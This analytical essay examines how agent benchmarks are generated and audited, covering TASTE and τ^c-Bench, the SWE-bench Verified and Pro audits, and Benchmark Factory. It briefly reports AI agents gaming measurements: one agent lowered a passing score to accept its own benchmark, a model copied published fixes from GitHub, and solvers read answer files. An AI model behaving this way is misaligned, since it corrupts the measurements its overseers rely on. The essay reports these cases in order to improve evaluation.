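Task authors usually imagine a customer with a problem, write the instruction, and then work out which tool calls solve it. As a result, nobody decides which combinations of tools the benchmark contains. *TOBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks in customer service and content creation, starts from "realistic user needs rather than synthetic tool combinations". A few of its tools account for most of the calls. This is consistent with Keren and colleagues' criticism of the usual method, although real requests may use tools just as unevenly.

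Starting from the sequence has the opposite risk, since many combinations of tools would never arise in a sensible request. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) deals with this by drawing a graph for each of its ten domains, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second may follow the first. People check the graph, and a program then samples paths through it. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) also samples paths from a graph of tools. To make tasks harder, it joins paths that share a tool or repeats a stretch in the middle of a path. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains.

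Tasks can also be generated from the policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) uses a generator called IntellAgent, which splits the policy into separate rules and links those likely to matter in the same request. A random walk along these links then selects the rules for each task. This approach targets differences that tool sequences miss, such as which rule makes a refusal correct. The paper also measures the share of a policy's rules for which at least three tasks include a request that the rule forbids. For the 50 airline tasks of τ³-Bench, this share was 31% with one judge model and 46% with another.

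### Sampling plausible sequences

TASTE learns which tools may follow each other. Its sampler is a trigram model, which picks each tool on the basis of the two before it. An ordinary trigram model would count how often each tool followed a given pair in known sequences. TASTE keeps two such tables, one for plausible sequences (C⁺) and one for implausible ones (C⁻). For a tool t after a context c, it turns the counts into two scores:

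S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁺(c) + Nλ₀)

S⁻(t | c) = (C⁻(c, t) + λ₀) / (C⁻(c) + Nλ₀)

C(c, t) is the number of times t followed c, C(c) is the total for all tools after c, and N is the number of tools. The small constant λ₀, set to 0.1, keeps the score of an unseen tool above zero. The probability of choosing t is then proportional to

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^E,

where λ sets the weight of the negative evidence (1 in the published runs) and E controls how strongly the sampler favours the best options.

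In an invented example with 14 tools, the last two calls looked up a reservation and cancelled it. This context has occurred 10 times in plausible sequences and 8 times in implausible ones.

| Next tool | Plausible count | Implausible count | S⁺ | S⁻ | S⁺ / S⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_certificate` | 6 | 1 | 0.535 | 0.117 | 4.57 |
| `search_direct_flight` | 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.82 |
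| `update_reservation_flights` | 0 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.543 | 0.016 |

The positive table alone can't distinguish the last two tools, because neither has followed this context in a plausible sequence. A flight change makes little sense after a cancellation, and the negative table makes the untried search about 50 times as likely as the flight change. The sampler can therefore try new combinations while avoiding known mistakes.

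The tables start with the sequences of the original tasks. TASTE then tries 3,000 times to sample a sequence, and Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each new one could solve a realistic request. Under its prompt, the model should reject a cancellation with no earlier lookup, for example, but accept an uncommon sequence unless it finds a specific flaw. TASTE adds every three-tool stretch of an accepted sequence to the plausible table. For a rejected sequence, it adds to the implausible table only the stretches that end at a faulty call, so that the sound steps around a mistake aren't treated as implausible too.

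Keren and colleagues call E a temperature and lower it from 3 to about 1.3 during training. In most language models a high temperature makes choices more random, but here E is an exponent, so a high value makes them less random. With E at 3, the certificate in the example is about 170 times as likely as the search, compared with 5.5 times at E = 1. As written, the formula strongly favors familiar patterns at first and gives less familiar ones more weight as evidence accumulates.

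A trigram model bases each call on only the two before it, so it can't account for a cancellation five calls earlier. Tool names also don't show whether a later change concerns the same reservation. The judge reads whole sequences, so it can catch some of these problems.

The sampler also draws a length for each sequence before choosing any tools. The lengths average between 10 and 11 calls, with a maximum of 15, whereas the original airline sequences average 2.8. Much of the extra structural difficulty in τ^c-Bench therefore comes from a setting its developers chose.

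### What the training contributes

When Keren and colleagues picked airline tools uniformly at random, 6.7% of the sequences were plausible. Using counts from the original tasks raised the share to 16.7% without training, and the full trained sampler reached 86.7%. Negative evidence added 10 percentage points after 400 attempts and 20 after 800. Using the negative table when sampling from the final model added another 10 points.

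These percentages match 2, 5 and 26 sequences out of 30, so the samples were probably that small. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2–21% for random picking and 70–95% for the trained sampler. The overall improvement is clear, but a 10-point effect is only three sequences and could be chance. The share also appears to be the rate at which the judge accepts sequences, and the sampler was trained on the same judge's verdicts. Any consistent error by the judge would therefore raise the figure.

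TASTE had 68 distinct sequences to GPT-6 Luna's 56, but counting only plausible ones could remove most of that lead. If 86.7% of TASTE's distinct sequences and all of GPT-6 Luna's were plausible, the counts would be 59 and 56.

### Choosing representatives

For each domain, TASTE draws 2,000 distinct sequences from the trained sampler and uses k-medoids clustering to divide them into as many clusters as the benchmark needs tasks (50 for airline, 114 each for retail and telecom). A medoid is the cluster member with the smallest total distance to the other members. The algorithm picks initial medoids, assigns every sequence to the nearest one, finds the new medoid of each cluster, and repeats these last two steps until the medoids stop changing. Each final medoid becomes the tool sequence of one task.

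Distance here means the weighted edit distance. Keren and colleagues found that the ordinary edit distance produced clusters that mixed sequences with different purposes, while the weighted version produced recognisable groups, such as booking a flight or cancelling with a refund. In three clusters they chose as illustrations, sequences in the same cluster were between 1.0 and 3.98 apart, while the closest two medoids were 5.31 apart.

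The judge then reviews each medoid. If it rejects one, TASTE tries the next most central member of the same cluster, so the replacement should still represent a similar procedure. If the judge rejects every member, TASTE draws new sequences and repeats the clustering, keeping the accepted medoids fixed.

Choosing central sequences is meant to meet the coverage criterion's requirement for common patterns of tool use. But a medoid is typical only of the sampler's output, and the sampler learned from requests that a language model generated as plausible. Each cluster also gets one task, regardless of its size. The method spreads tasks across different procedures but doesn't show how often customers need any of them.

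### From tool names to a customer

In the last stage, a language model invents a customer whose requests call for the chosen sequence. The airline task about Liam Cohen began as this list:

1. `get_user_details`
2. `get_reservation_details`
3. `search_onestop_flight`
4. `update_reservation_flights`
5. `list_all_airports`
6. `get_reservation_details`
7. `get_user_details`
8. `update_reservation_baggages`
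9. `search_direct_flight`
10. `send_certificate`

The model used a delayed flight to explain the flight change and the certificate, and a second trip to explain the baggage update. To account for the other calls, the base task has Cohen ask for a list of airports to plan a future holiday, ask the agent to recheck the customer profile before adding bags, and ask about an unrelated flight from Seattle to Los Angeles. Some of the requests seem contrived, probably because the prompt requires a scenario that forces the calls into exactly this order, even though final-state evaluation doesn't check the order.

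A second model call creates the customer, reservations and other records that the task needs. The task then has to pass the rule-based checks, and a language model compares it with the policy. This model is told to reject only tasks that no competent agent could get right, so an instruction that allows two good outcomes can pass. Finally, the verifier agent attempts the task. When a check fails, TASTE asks a model to repair the task before generating it again, and any replacement sequence comes from the same cluster. TASTE then evolves the valid base tasks.

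Gemini 3 Flash judges the sequences, writes the base tasks and acts as the verifier agent. Keren and colleagues say that the effect of changing the generator or verifier is still unknown. Evidence from IntellAgent suggests that the choice of generator affects task quality. Koren and colleagues had five models, from GPT-5.4 to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, generate 975 airline and retail tasks with the same pipeline. Stronger models generally produced tasks whose expected behaviour fitted the instruction and policy better. Language models rated this fit, and their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with those of a person who rated 50 of the tasks.

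Task writing is still difficult for current agents in other settings. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent receives an existing task and a record of a model's performance on it, and must write one new task with a similar structure that exercises the same kinds of behaviour. None of the agents scored above 20 out of 100.

### What $725 buys

The sampling and clustering stages cost about $10 per domain. The last stage cost $2.50 per task, which brought the total for the 278 tasks of τ^c-Bench to $725. Running the agents on the benchmarks cost another $520.

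*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $35–40 per accepted task, more than ten times that of TASTE. Its system starts from a short hint and builds a task in a computing environment with email, a calendar, files and other applications. The system rebuilds the environment twice to check that the result is the same, and a task needs 2.67 rounds of repair on average. TASTE is cheaper partly because it extends a simulated business that already has tools, a policy and a database. A developer who starts without these would have to pay for them separately.

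### The scores on τ^c-Bench

Keren and colleagues tested six agents with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated user and five of them with GPT-5.2. Each cell shows the percentage of successful runs on the corrected original tasks, then on τ^c-Bench.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User: Gemini 3 Flash** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 21 | 79 → 36 | 35 → 27 |
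| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Qwen-32B | 50 → 13 | 48 → 27 | 40 → 38 |
| deepseek-3.1 | 49 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 53 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |
| **User: GPT-5.2** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82 → 56 | 87 → 55 | 94 → 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 → 36 | 60 → 50 | 46 → 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 → 34 | 69 → 61 | 62 → 47 |
| Qwen-32B | 36 → 10 | 56 → 39 | 28 → 31 |
| deepseek-3.1 | 48 → 36 | 67 → 54 | 80 → 61 |

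Scores fell in 31 of the 33 comparisons, so the new tasks are harder for most of these agents. The exceptions were deepseek-3.1, which stayed at 47% on retail tasks, and Qwen-32B, which gained three points in telecom.

The abstract overstates the fall for Gemini 3 Flash. It gives a drop from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but 0.28 is a pass^3 score (success in all three runs of a task), while the original range contains only pass^1 scores. It also omits the agent's original airline score of 0.72. Across all six settings, pass^1 fell from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61. In the five settings that the abstract's original range covers, pass^1 fell to 0.44–0.61. The largest reported drop, 80%, is also in pass^3, and the largest in pass^1 is 74%.

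### Whether the harder tasks separate agents

The gap between the best and worst agents shrank in four of the six combinations of domain and user. This is a warning sign, but the gap depends on only two agents and doesn't account for chance. In τ^c-Bench, Qwen-32B comes last in five of the six combinations, so the gap mostly measures how far it trails the best agent.

The next table uses more of the data by counting the pairs of agents whose scores differ significantly, meaning by more than 1.96 unpaired standard errors. It treats each score as the result of one run per task.

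| Domain and simulated user | Pairs | Separated, original tasks | Separated, τ^c-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Retail, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Telecom, Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Telecom, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In airline, the number of separated pairs rose from 9 to 16 out of 25. In retail and telecom together, it fell from 39 to 27 out of 50. The range does not reflect all of the improvement in airline, because the range with GPT-5.2 as the user was 46 points on both sets of tasks. The counts are approximate, because two of the original telecom pairs are close to the threshold and a task-by-task comparison would probably separate more pairs on both sets. But a method that reliably improved separation should not separate so many fewer pairs in two of three domains.

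The gap between the top two agents grew in four of the six settings, which is a more favourable result. The increase was 15 points on the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the user. With GPT-5.2 as the user, however, the gap shrank by 12 points in retail and 14 in telecom, so the average gap was about 10 points on both sets.

The telecom result is hard to attribute to a change in average difficulty alone. On the original tasks with GPT-5.2 as the user, Gemini 3 Flash scored 94% and deepseek-3.1 scored 80%. If the new tasks were all equally difficult and the two agents averaged 61% on them, the Rasch model would predict scores of about 77% and 45% from that difference in ability. Instead, both scored 61% on the new tasks. Chance could explain some of this, but the new tasks may also depend less on whatever gave Gemini 3 Flash its lead.

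The newest agent in the main table is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. Nobody seems to have published τ^c-Bench scores for later models, so it is unknown whether the benchmark distinguishes between the strongest agents of late 2026.

### The AppWorld extension

For AppWorld, Keren and colleagues took the sequences of app calls from 147 reference programs, sampled and clustered new sequences, and had GPT-5.4 turn them into 50 base tasks. They then made harder versions, using Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the targets. Each agent attempted each task once (success rates in %):

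| Agent | 24 original tasks | 50 base tasks | 50 hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 84 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 |

The method also works for agents that write code, and hardening lowered every score by 24 to 34 points. But the original tasks distinguished between the agents better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 21 of the 24 original tasks and DeepSeek-3.1 solved 10, a difference that is statistically significant regardless of how many tasks both solved. On the 50 hardened tasks, they solved 28 and 27.

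DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wasn't one of the agents the tasks were hardened against, came first on the hardened tasks and lost the fewest points. Tasks tuned against particular agents may lower those agents' scores most, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead of two tasks is weak evidence of this.

### Making separation a condition of acceptance

TASTE accepts a task if the verifier agent can solve it, but never checks whether the finished set ranks agents correctly. Benchmark Factory, Shahidi and colleagues' system, starts from that check, using a five-point margin between models and a 10–85% band for pass rates.

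τ^c-Bench does well by this standard. All its scores lie between 10% and 72%, whereas some agents exceed 85% on the original tasks in four of the six settings. The clearest expected order in the table is that Gemini 3 Flash should beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it does so by 5 to 28 points. Yet its lead was larger on the original tasks in five of the six settings. A minimum margin can confirm that a benchmark ranks two models correctly, but it doesn't show that the benchmark separates them better than an older one.

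Benchmark Factory builds a benchmark in rounds. An agent writes a query to select past code changes, runs four models on about 120 of them, and looks for the cause if the results don't meet the requirements. It can then change the query, how the tasks are presented or the software that runs them, or remove defective tasks. It changes the score needed to pass only as a last resort. The agent may not change the grader or the expected order of the models without outside evidence for the change, because otherwise it could get the desired result by altering the measurement.

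The order of repairs matters, as an early failure showed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for one team because its model identifier was invalid. The agent interpreted the 0% as low ability, lowered the passing score from 80 to 60, and accepted the benchmark. Shahidi and colleagues withdrew the acceptance, and the system now checks that runs worked properly before it interprets their scores.

Models can also appear in the expected order for the wrong reasons. Shahidi and colleagues tried a grader that read an agent's account of its work but never looked at the code. Its average scores ranked all five pairs of models correctly. The benchmark failed only because 90–96% of runs passed, and it would have been accepted if the passing score for runs had been exactly 94.

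The requirements also don't guarantee that individual tasks are valid. Experts reviewed 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks and rated six as poor, mostly because the descriptions were unclear or incomplete. They also reviewed 58 verdicts and found five wrong, all of them false fails. In each case, the description omitted details of the original code change, and the grader penalised the agent for not supplying them. Tasks like these can lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the models' ranking. TASTE checks individual tasks more directly, since its verifier agent has to reach the target state.

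### An agent that revises its own benchmark

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent more freedom. In their AutoBenchmark loop, the agent, Muse Spark 1.1, decides what to measure, creates ten tasks with reference solutions, and revises them over ten rounds. Muse Spark and the much weaker Muse Glimmer 30B both attempt the tasks. The loop continues from the version on which Muse Spark scores lowest, provided that a judge model rates it valid, correct, feasible and useful, and approves it overall.

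That condition is necessary because an impossible task lowers scores just as a difficult one does. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but the judge found it infeasible. The loop went back to the third version and eventually reached 43.5 with a version that met all the judge's criteria. In another case, the solvers could read files that contained the answers, and their high scores would have looked the same if the tasks had been easy.

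Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave. The directed versions test whether an AI can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection to a paper. The table shows average scores on the selected versions. The loop did not use the models in the last two columns.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer 30B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
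| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed brief and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without direction, the agent produced a nearly saturated benchmark, and a one-sentence brief helped little. The detailed brief lowered all four scores and gave the widest range, 27 points. The two outside models' scores also dropped, which is good evidence that the tasks weren't difficult only for the models in the loop. But Muse Spark scored below the weaker Muse Glimmer, possibly because the loop selects the version on which Muse Spark does worst. With ten tasks and one attempt at each, luck could also explain that order.

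The undirected agent chose its own topic in a single run, so the first row may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to human help. In a second, fairer experiment, Li and colleagues ran five rounds of a benchmark about bugs that quietly worsen the training of a model, then split the run into two branches. In one branch, a person told the agent to use complete source files, jobs lasting several hours and tests of the program's behaviour. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the version selected from that branch and 83.8 on the version selected from the other. Muse Spark scored 64.2 and 88.1. The branches had the same topic, sources and history, so the advice is the most likely cause of the difference, although there was only one pair of branches.

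## Where the three criteria conflict

Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible, for example because their tests require something that isn't in the instructions. Every agent fails those 25. A weak agent also fails many of the other 475, so the impossible tasks are a small share of its failures. That share grows as agents improve.

| Sound tasks solved | Score on all 500 | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on broken tasks | Broken share of failures |
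|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 95 | 25 | 21% |
| 95% | 90% | 24 | 25 | 51% |
| 99% | 94% | 5 | 25 | 84% |

Making a benchmark more difficult can make it less valid. A developer who wants a harder benchmark will be inclined to keep only the tasks that the best agent fails, which include any impossible ones. If about 5% of the original tasks are impossible and the agent solves 95% of the rest, about half of the tasks in the new benchmark will be impossible. Scores will be low, and the developer could easily mistake this for success.

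*Good Benchmarks* (2026), by developers who wrote tasks for Terminal-Bench, describes task writers who start with a prompt that works and remove words until the model fails. Such tasks become trivial once they are properly specified.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had experts screen the tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged.

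They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). On 49 tasks, the tests required details of one specific implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. On 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these descriptions covered a single bug, but the original code change fixed three and the tests checked all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous defects.

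The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where defects should be concentrated. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the defect rate for all of SWE-bench Verified would be 16.4%, but the audit didn't review those tasks. Tasks that o3 always passed may instead have weak tests, like those that Yu and colleagues strengthened.

Agents can sometimes pass a defective task. Dong and colleagues report that the ten best agents in September 2026 together solved 91% of the benchmark, or about 455 tasks. OpenAI faulted 82 tasks, leaving 418, so the ten agents must have passed at least 37 of the faulted ones between them. An agent may sometimes guess the right name or infer it from the surrounding code.

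A model may solve a task because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning includes a note that Django, the web framework used in the task, may have added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more signs of memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 was given the answers, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Broken tasks can therefore separate agents, but the differences in score partly reflect what the agents saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended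 SWE-bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted about five months. Frontier models' pass rates on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task in its code repository, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

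The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%). The main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, tests that checked too little and misleading prompts. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It withdrew its recommendation, advised developers to examine results carefully, and called for new benchmarks built by experienced programmers.

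Both percentages use all 731 tasks as the denominator, so they count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound although neither review covered them. Among the flagged tasks alone, the shares are 70% and 87%. As in the first audit, the selected subset doesn't show the defect rate of the whole benchmark.

The scores again show that models could pass many of the broken tasks. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 others. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes must be on broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, since they were the problem the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

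### How the makers repaired SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, published a revised version in October. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. That is 66% of the benchmark, but the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because the 66% counts any change specific to a task. On 223 tasks, the only such change was to grading files, for example to a script that ran more tests than necessary.

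They also found that a frontier model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Copying may therefore have contributed to the steep rise in scores, along with real improvement.

Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%, and the weakest of the eleven systems solves 87.2%. The repaired benchmark is more valid but leaves the strongest systems almost no room to score higher. The high scores are partly due to newer models, which would have scored higher on the old version too. Dan and colleagues argue that the full set still separates weaker systems. They offer a "Hard" split for stronger ones, with 51 tasks chosen from those that models had failed. Scores on this split range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

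Repairing a benchmark can also shrink it. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with faulty tests instead of writing new tests, which removed 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, kept more of the faulty tasks. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), it collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

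Stricter filtering removes even more tasks. The filter in *BenchChecker* (2026) leaves 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One leading agent's score falls from 78.8% to 74.7%, and its standard error grows from 1.8 to 3.3 points. Of the 42 tasks that annotators expected to take one to four hours, 25 remain, too few to compare agents usefully on long tasks.

### When some agent must solve every task

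Accepting a task only after an agent has solved it excludes impossible tasks, but it also limits the benchmark's difficulty to what that agent can solve. Suppose that 100 candidate tasks include 10 broken ones and 20 sound ones that the filtering agent can't solve. The filter removes all 30, including the 20 that would have measured future progress. The filtering agent and a much stronger agent that could have solved those 20 then both score 100%.

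Repeated attempts make it possible to show that somewhat harder tasks can be solved. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task in one run has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs. But more runs also give the agent more chances to make a lucky guess or find a loophole in the checker, so a single success becomes weaker evidence that the task is sound.

Giving the verifier hints raises the ceiling on task difficulty further. With hints, Gemini 3 Flash, the verifier agent in TASTE, reached the target on every task that Keren and colleagues accepted into τ^c-Bench. Without hints, it solved only 34–61% of them, depending on the domain and the simulated user. Difficulty is still somewhat limited because the verifier also rejects some valid tasks, and TASTE's milder rewrites make others easier.

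Checking tasks with human solvers doesn't depend on what models can do. After changing an instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the change only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This tests an instruction better than reading it does, because a reader may not notice that a detail the solver needs is missing. But it is slow, and the tasks still can't be harder than an available engineer can manage. The engineers' review of the 200 flagged tasks took 404 hours, about two hours per task.

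In AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues wanted tasks that the agent writing them could not solve, so they couldn't rely on a strong solver to certify the tasks. Instead, they replay each task's reference solution and require it to score at least 0.9 on the real checker before any model attempts the task. But a reference solution can use information that the instruction omits and still pass.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) partly closes this gap for 100 programming tasks written by engineers. The checker must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment. For 35 tasks, it must also accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it must reject a cheating one. The alternative solution can reveal tests that fit only the task author's code, although it may rest on the same unstated assumptions if the same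 author wrote it.

The remaining option is to keep the tasks that no agent solves and read them. Keren and colleagues did this with the 15 unsolved tasks in τ^c-Bench and judged all of them valid. That result differs greatly from OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two sets of tasks had been checked differently beforehand. The verifier had already reached the target on each of the 15 or on its easier base version, whereas the experts who screened SWE-bench Verified reviewed the tasks without having to solve them. Keren and colleagues were also checking their own benchmark, and authors may overlook a gap because they know what they meant. Still, their result is a good argument against deleting a task simply because every agent fails it.

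Developers can also build hard tasks from parts that agents have already solved. *CodeWalk* (2026) places several bugs in one program. GPT-5.6 Sol fixes every bug that appears alone but solves only 78.6% of the tasks that combine these bugs, so the drop must come from handling several at once. *Good Benchmarks* discourages tasks that merely string small jobs together, but makes an exception when the benchmark is meant to test coordination.

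### Rare procedures are harder to get right

Better coverage requires procedures that the existing tasks lack, but many unfamiliar combinations of tools make no sense, as random sampling of airline tools showed. Verifying the tasks afterwards can't fully solve this problem, because a verifier's precision falls when more of the candidates are invalid. In a finished benchmark, tasks with unusual procedures are therefore likely to be faulty more often than the rest.

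Strict checks can also bias which tasks a benchmark covers. When TASTE replaces sequences that keep failing its checks, each replacement is reasonable, but together they favour procedures for which a language model can easily invent a customer. The edit distance between tasks might not reveal this bias, because a replacement can be as far from the other clusters as the original was.

Automated filters also reject sound tasks. ExLabel, a filter for programming tasks presented in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), wrongly rejects 3.3% of clear descriptions and 15.1% of adequate test suites. It classifies each task using similar past cases, so it seems plausible that it makes more mistakes on tasks unlike those cases. If so, it would reduce coverage more than these averages suggest.

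### More procedures or more tasks for each

Coverage and separation compete for the same budget. *Position* (2026) argues that adding tasks does little to stabilise rankings if the new tasks resemble the old ones, because they don't provide independent evidence. A formula from survey sampling shows how much is lost. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, with m tasks for each procedure. For each task, take the difference between two agents' results, and let ρ be the correlation between these differences on two tasks with the same procedure. The benchmark is then worth

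n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. If ρ is 0.3, 100 tasks on 100 procedures are worth 100, but 100 tasks on 20 procedures are worth only 45. At equal cost per task, wider coverage also improves separation, so there is no conflict.

The criteria conflict when a new procedure is expensive to set up. In the next example, each procedure costs $900 to design, each task costs another $100, and the developer has $20,000.

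| Tasks per procedure | Procedures | Total tasks | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 14 | 70 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |

Separation is best here with about five tasks per procedure, but that leaves out six of the 20 procedures the budget could have covered. In TASTE, by contrast, sampling a new procedure costs almost nothing compared with writing a task, so it makes sense to give every task its own procedure.

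The formula assumes that the procedures are a sample from a larger set. A company that cares about exactly ten procedures needs many tasks for each, especially if it wants to know which agent is better at cancellations. One cancellation task isn't enough to determine that, however many other procedures the benchmark covers.

Selecting for difficulty can narrow coverage too. Thirty-nine engineers helped write tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE, but after quality control and selection for difficulty, the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them. The set still spans 87 software projects and 11 programming languages, so the loss may be small. In a customer-service benchmark, the same selection could remove all simple cancellations because every leading agent handles them, even if cancellations make up most of the work.

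### Difficulty tuned to particular models

Selecting tasks by one agent's failures puts that agent at a disadvantage. Suppose agents A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, including 45 that both solve. If a developer keeps only the 40 tasks that A fails, A solves none of them and B solves 15, or 38%, even though the agents tied on the full set. If the developer instead keeps the 55 tasks that at least one agent fails, each agent solves 15, and they still tie because both influenced the selection equally.

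The Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2 may have this problem. Subtracting each system's results on the split from its results on the full set gives its score on the other 591 tasks.

| System | Hard split (51 tasks) | Other tasks (591) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Inkling | 56.9% | 92.7% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is about four points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on the other tasks but 29 points behind on the Hard split. Inkling is level with GPT-5.6 Terra on the other tasks but also 29 points behind on the Hard split. These gaps would be surprising if the Hard tasks differed from the others only in difficulty. One explanation is that the failures of Gemini and Inkling had more influence on which tasks were selected for the split. Another is that the Hard tasks require something that these two models lack, or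 that their shared scaffold handles badly.

Repairs can favour particular models as well. To find unfair tests, Dan and colleagues examined failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and flagged 54 tasks. This check would have missed a test that unfairly rejected only Gemini's solutions, though a separate comparison of instructions and tests might have caught it. The effect can't be large for most systems, which solve at least 87% of the repaired set.

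TASTE doesn't select tasks by an agent's failures, but Gemini models wrote, verified and hardened the tasks in τ^c-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash lost more percentage points than any other agent in five of the six combinations of domain and simulated user. The verifier removed tasks that it couldn't solve even with hints, which might have helped Gemini 3 Flash, but this agent usually had one of the highest scores on the original tasks and so had more points to lose. It is therefore hard to say whether the choice of generator mattered.

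In AutoBenchmark, replacing a one-sentence brief with a detailed one lowered the score of Claude Opus 5, which was held out of the loop, by 17 points on the benchmark about replies to reviewers. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, its score fell by only six points, from 90.7 to 84.4. Low scores from the models in the loop would have been weaker evidence, because the loop selects for those scores.

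Even a difficulty level that is fair to today's models can become outdated, as did the passing standard that Dong and colleagues tuned on 2025 models.

### Which criterion to apply first

In *How to Create a Benchmark*, a guide published in December, Steunebrink (2026) argues that tasks should have real business value, that domain experts should write or at least specify them, that their difficulty should suit frontier models, and that the results should include diagnostic detail as well as an average. Steunebrink also recommends control submissions, prepared solutions that the checker must grade correctly. One of the guide's examples is ExpertCrowd-SWE, which Steunebrink helped to build.

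In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues have tasks checked for validity before they select for difficulty. A task's author submits the request and a grading plan, and a reviewer must approve both before anyone builds the task. The author then writes the reference solution and the checker, confirms that both work, and runs a frontier model on the task five times. A senior engineer reviews the result. A task that models fail therefore can't enter the benchmark unless it has also passed these checks.

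They also restrict the sources of difficulty. A task may require an agent to combine several parts of a program or discover an unwritten convention in the code, but it may not depend on a fact missing from the repository. For customer-service tasks, an equivalent rule would let a customer withhold a detail until the agent asks, but not permanently.

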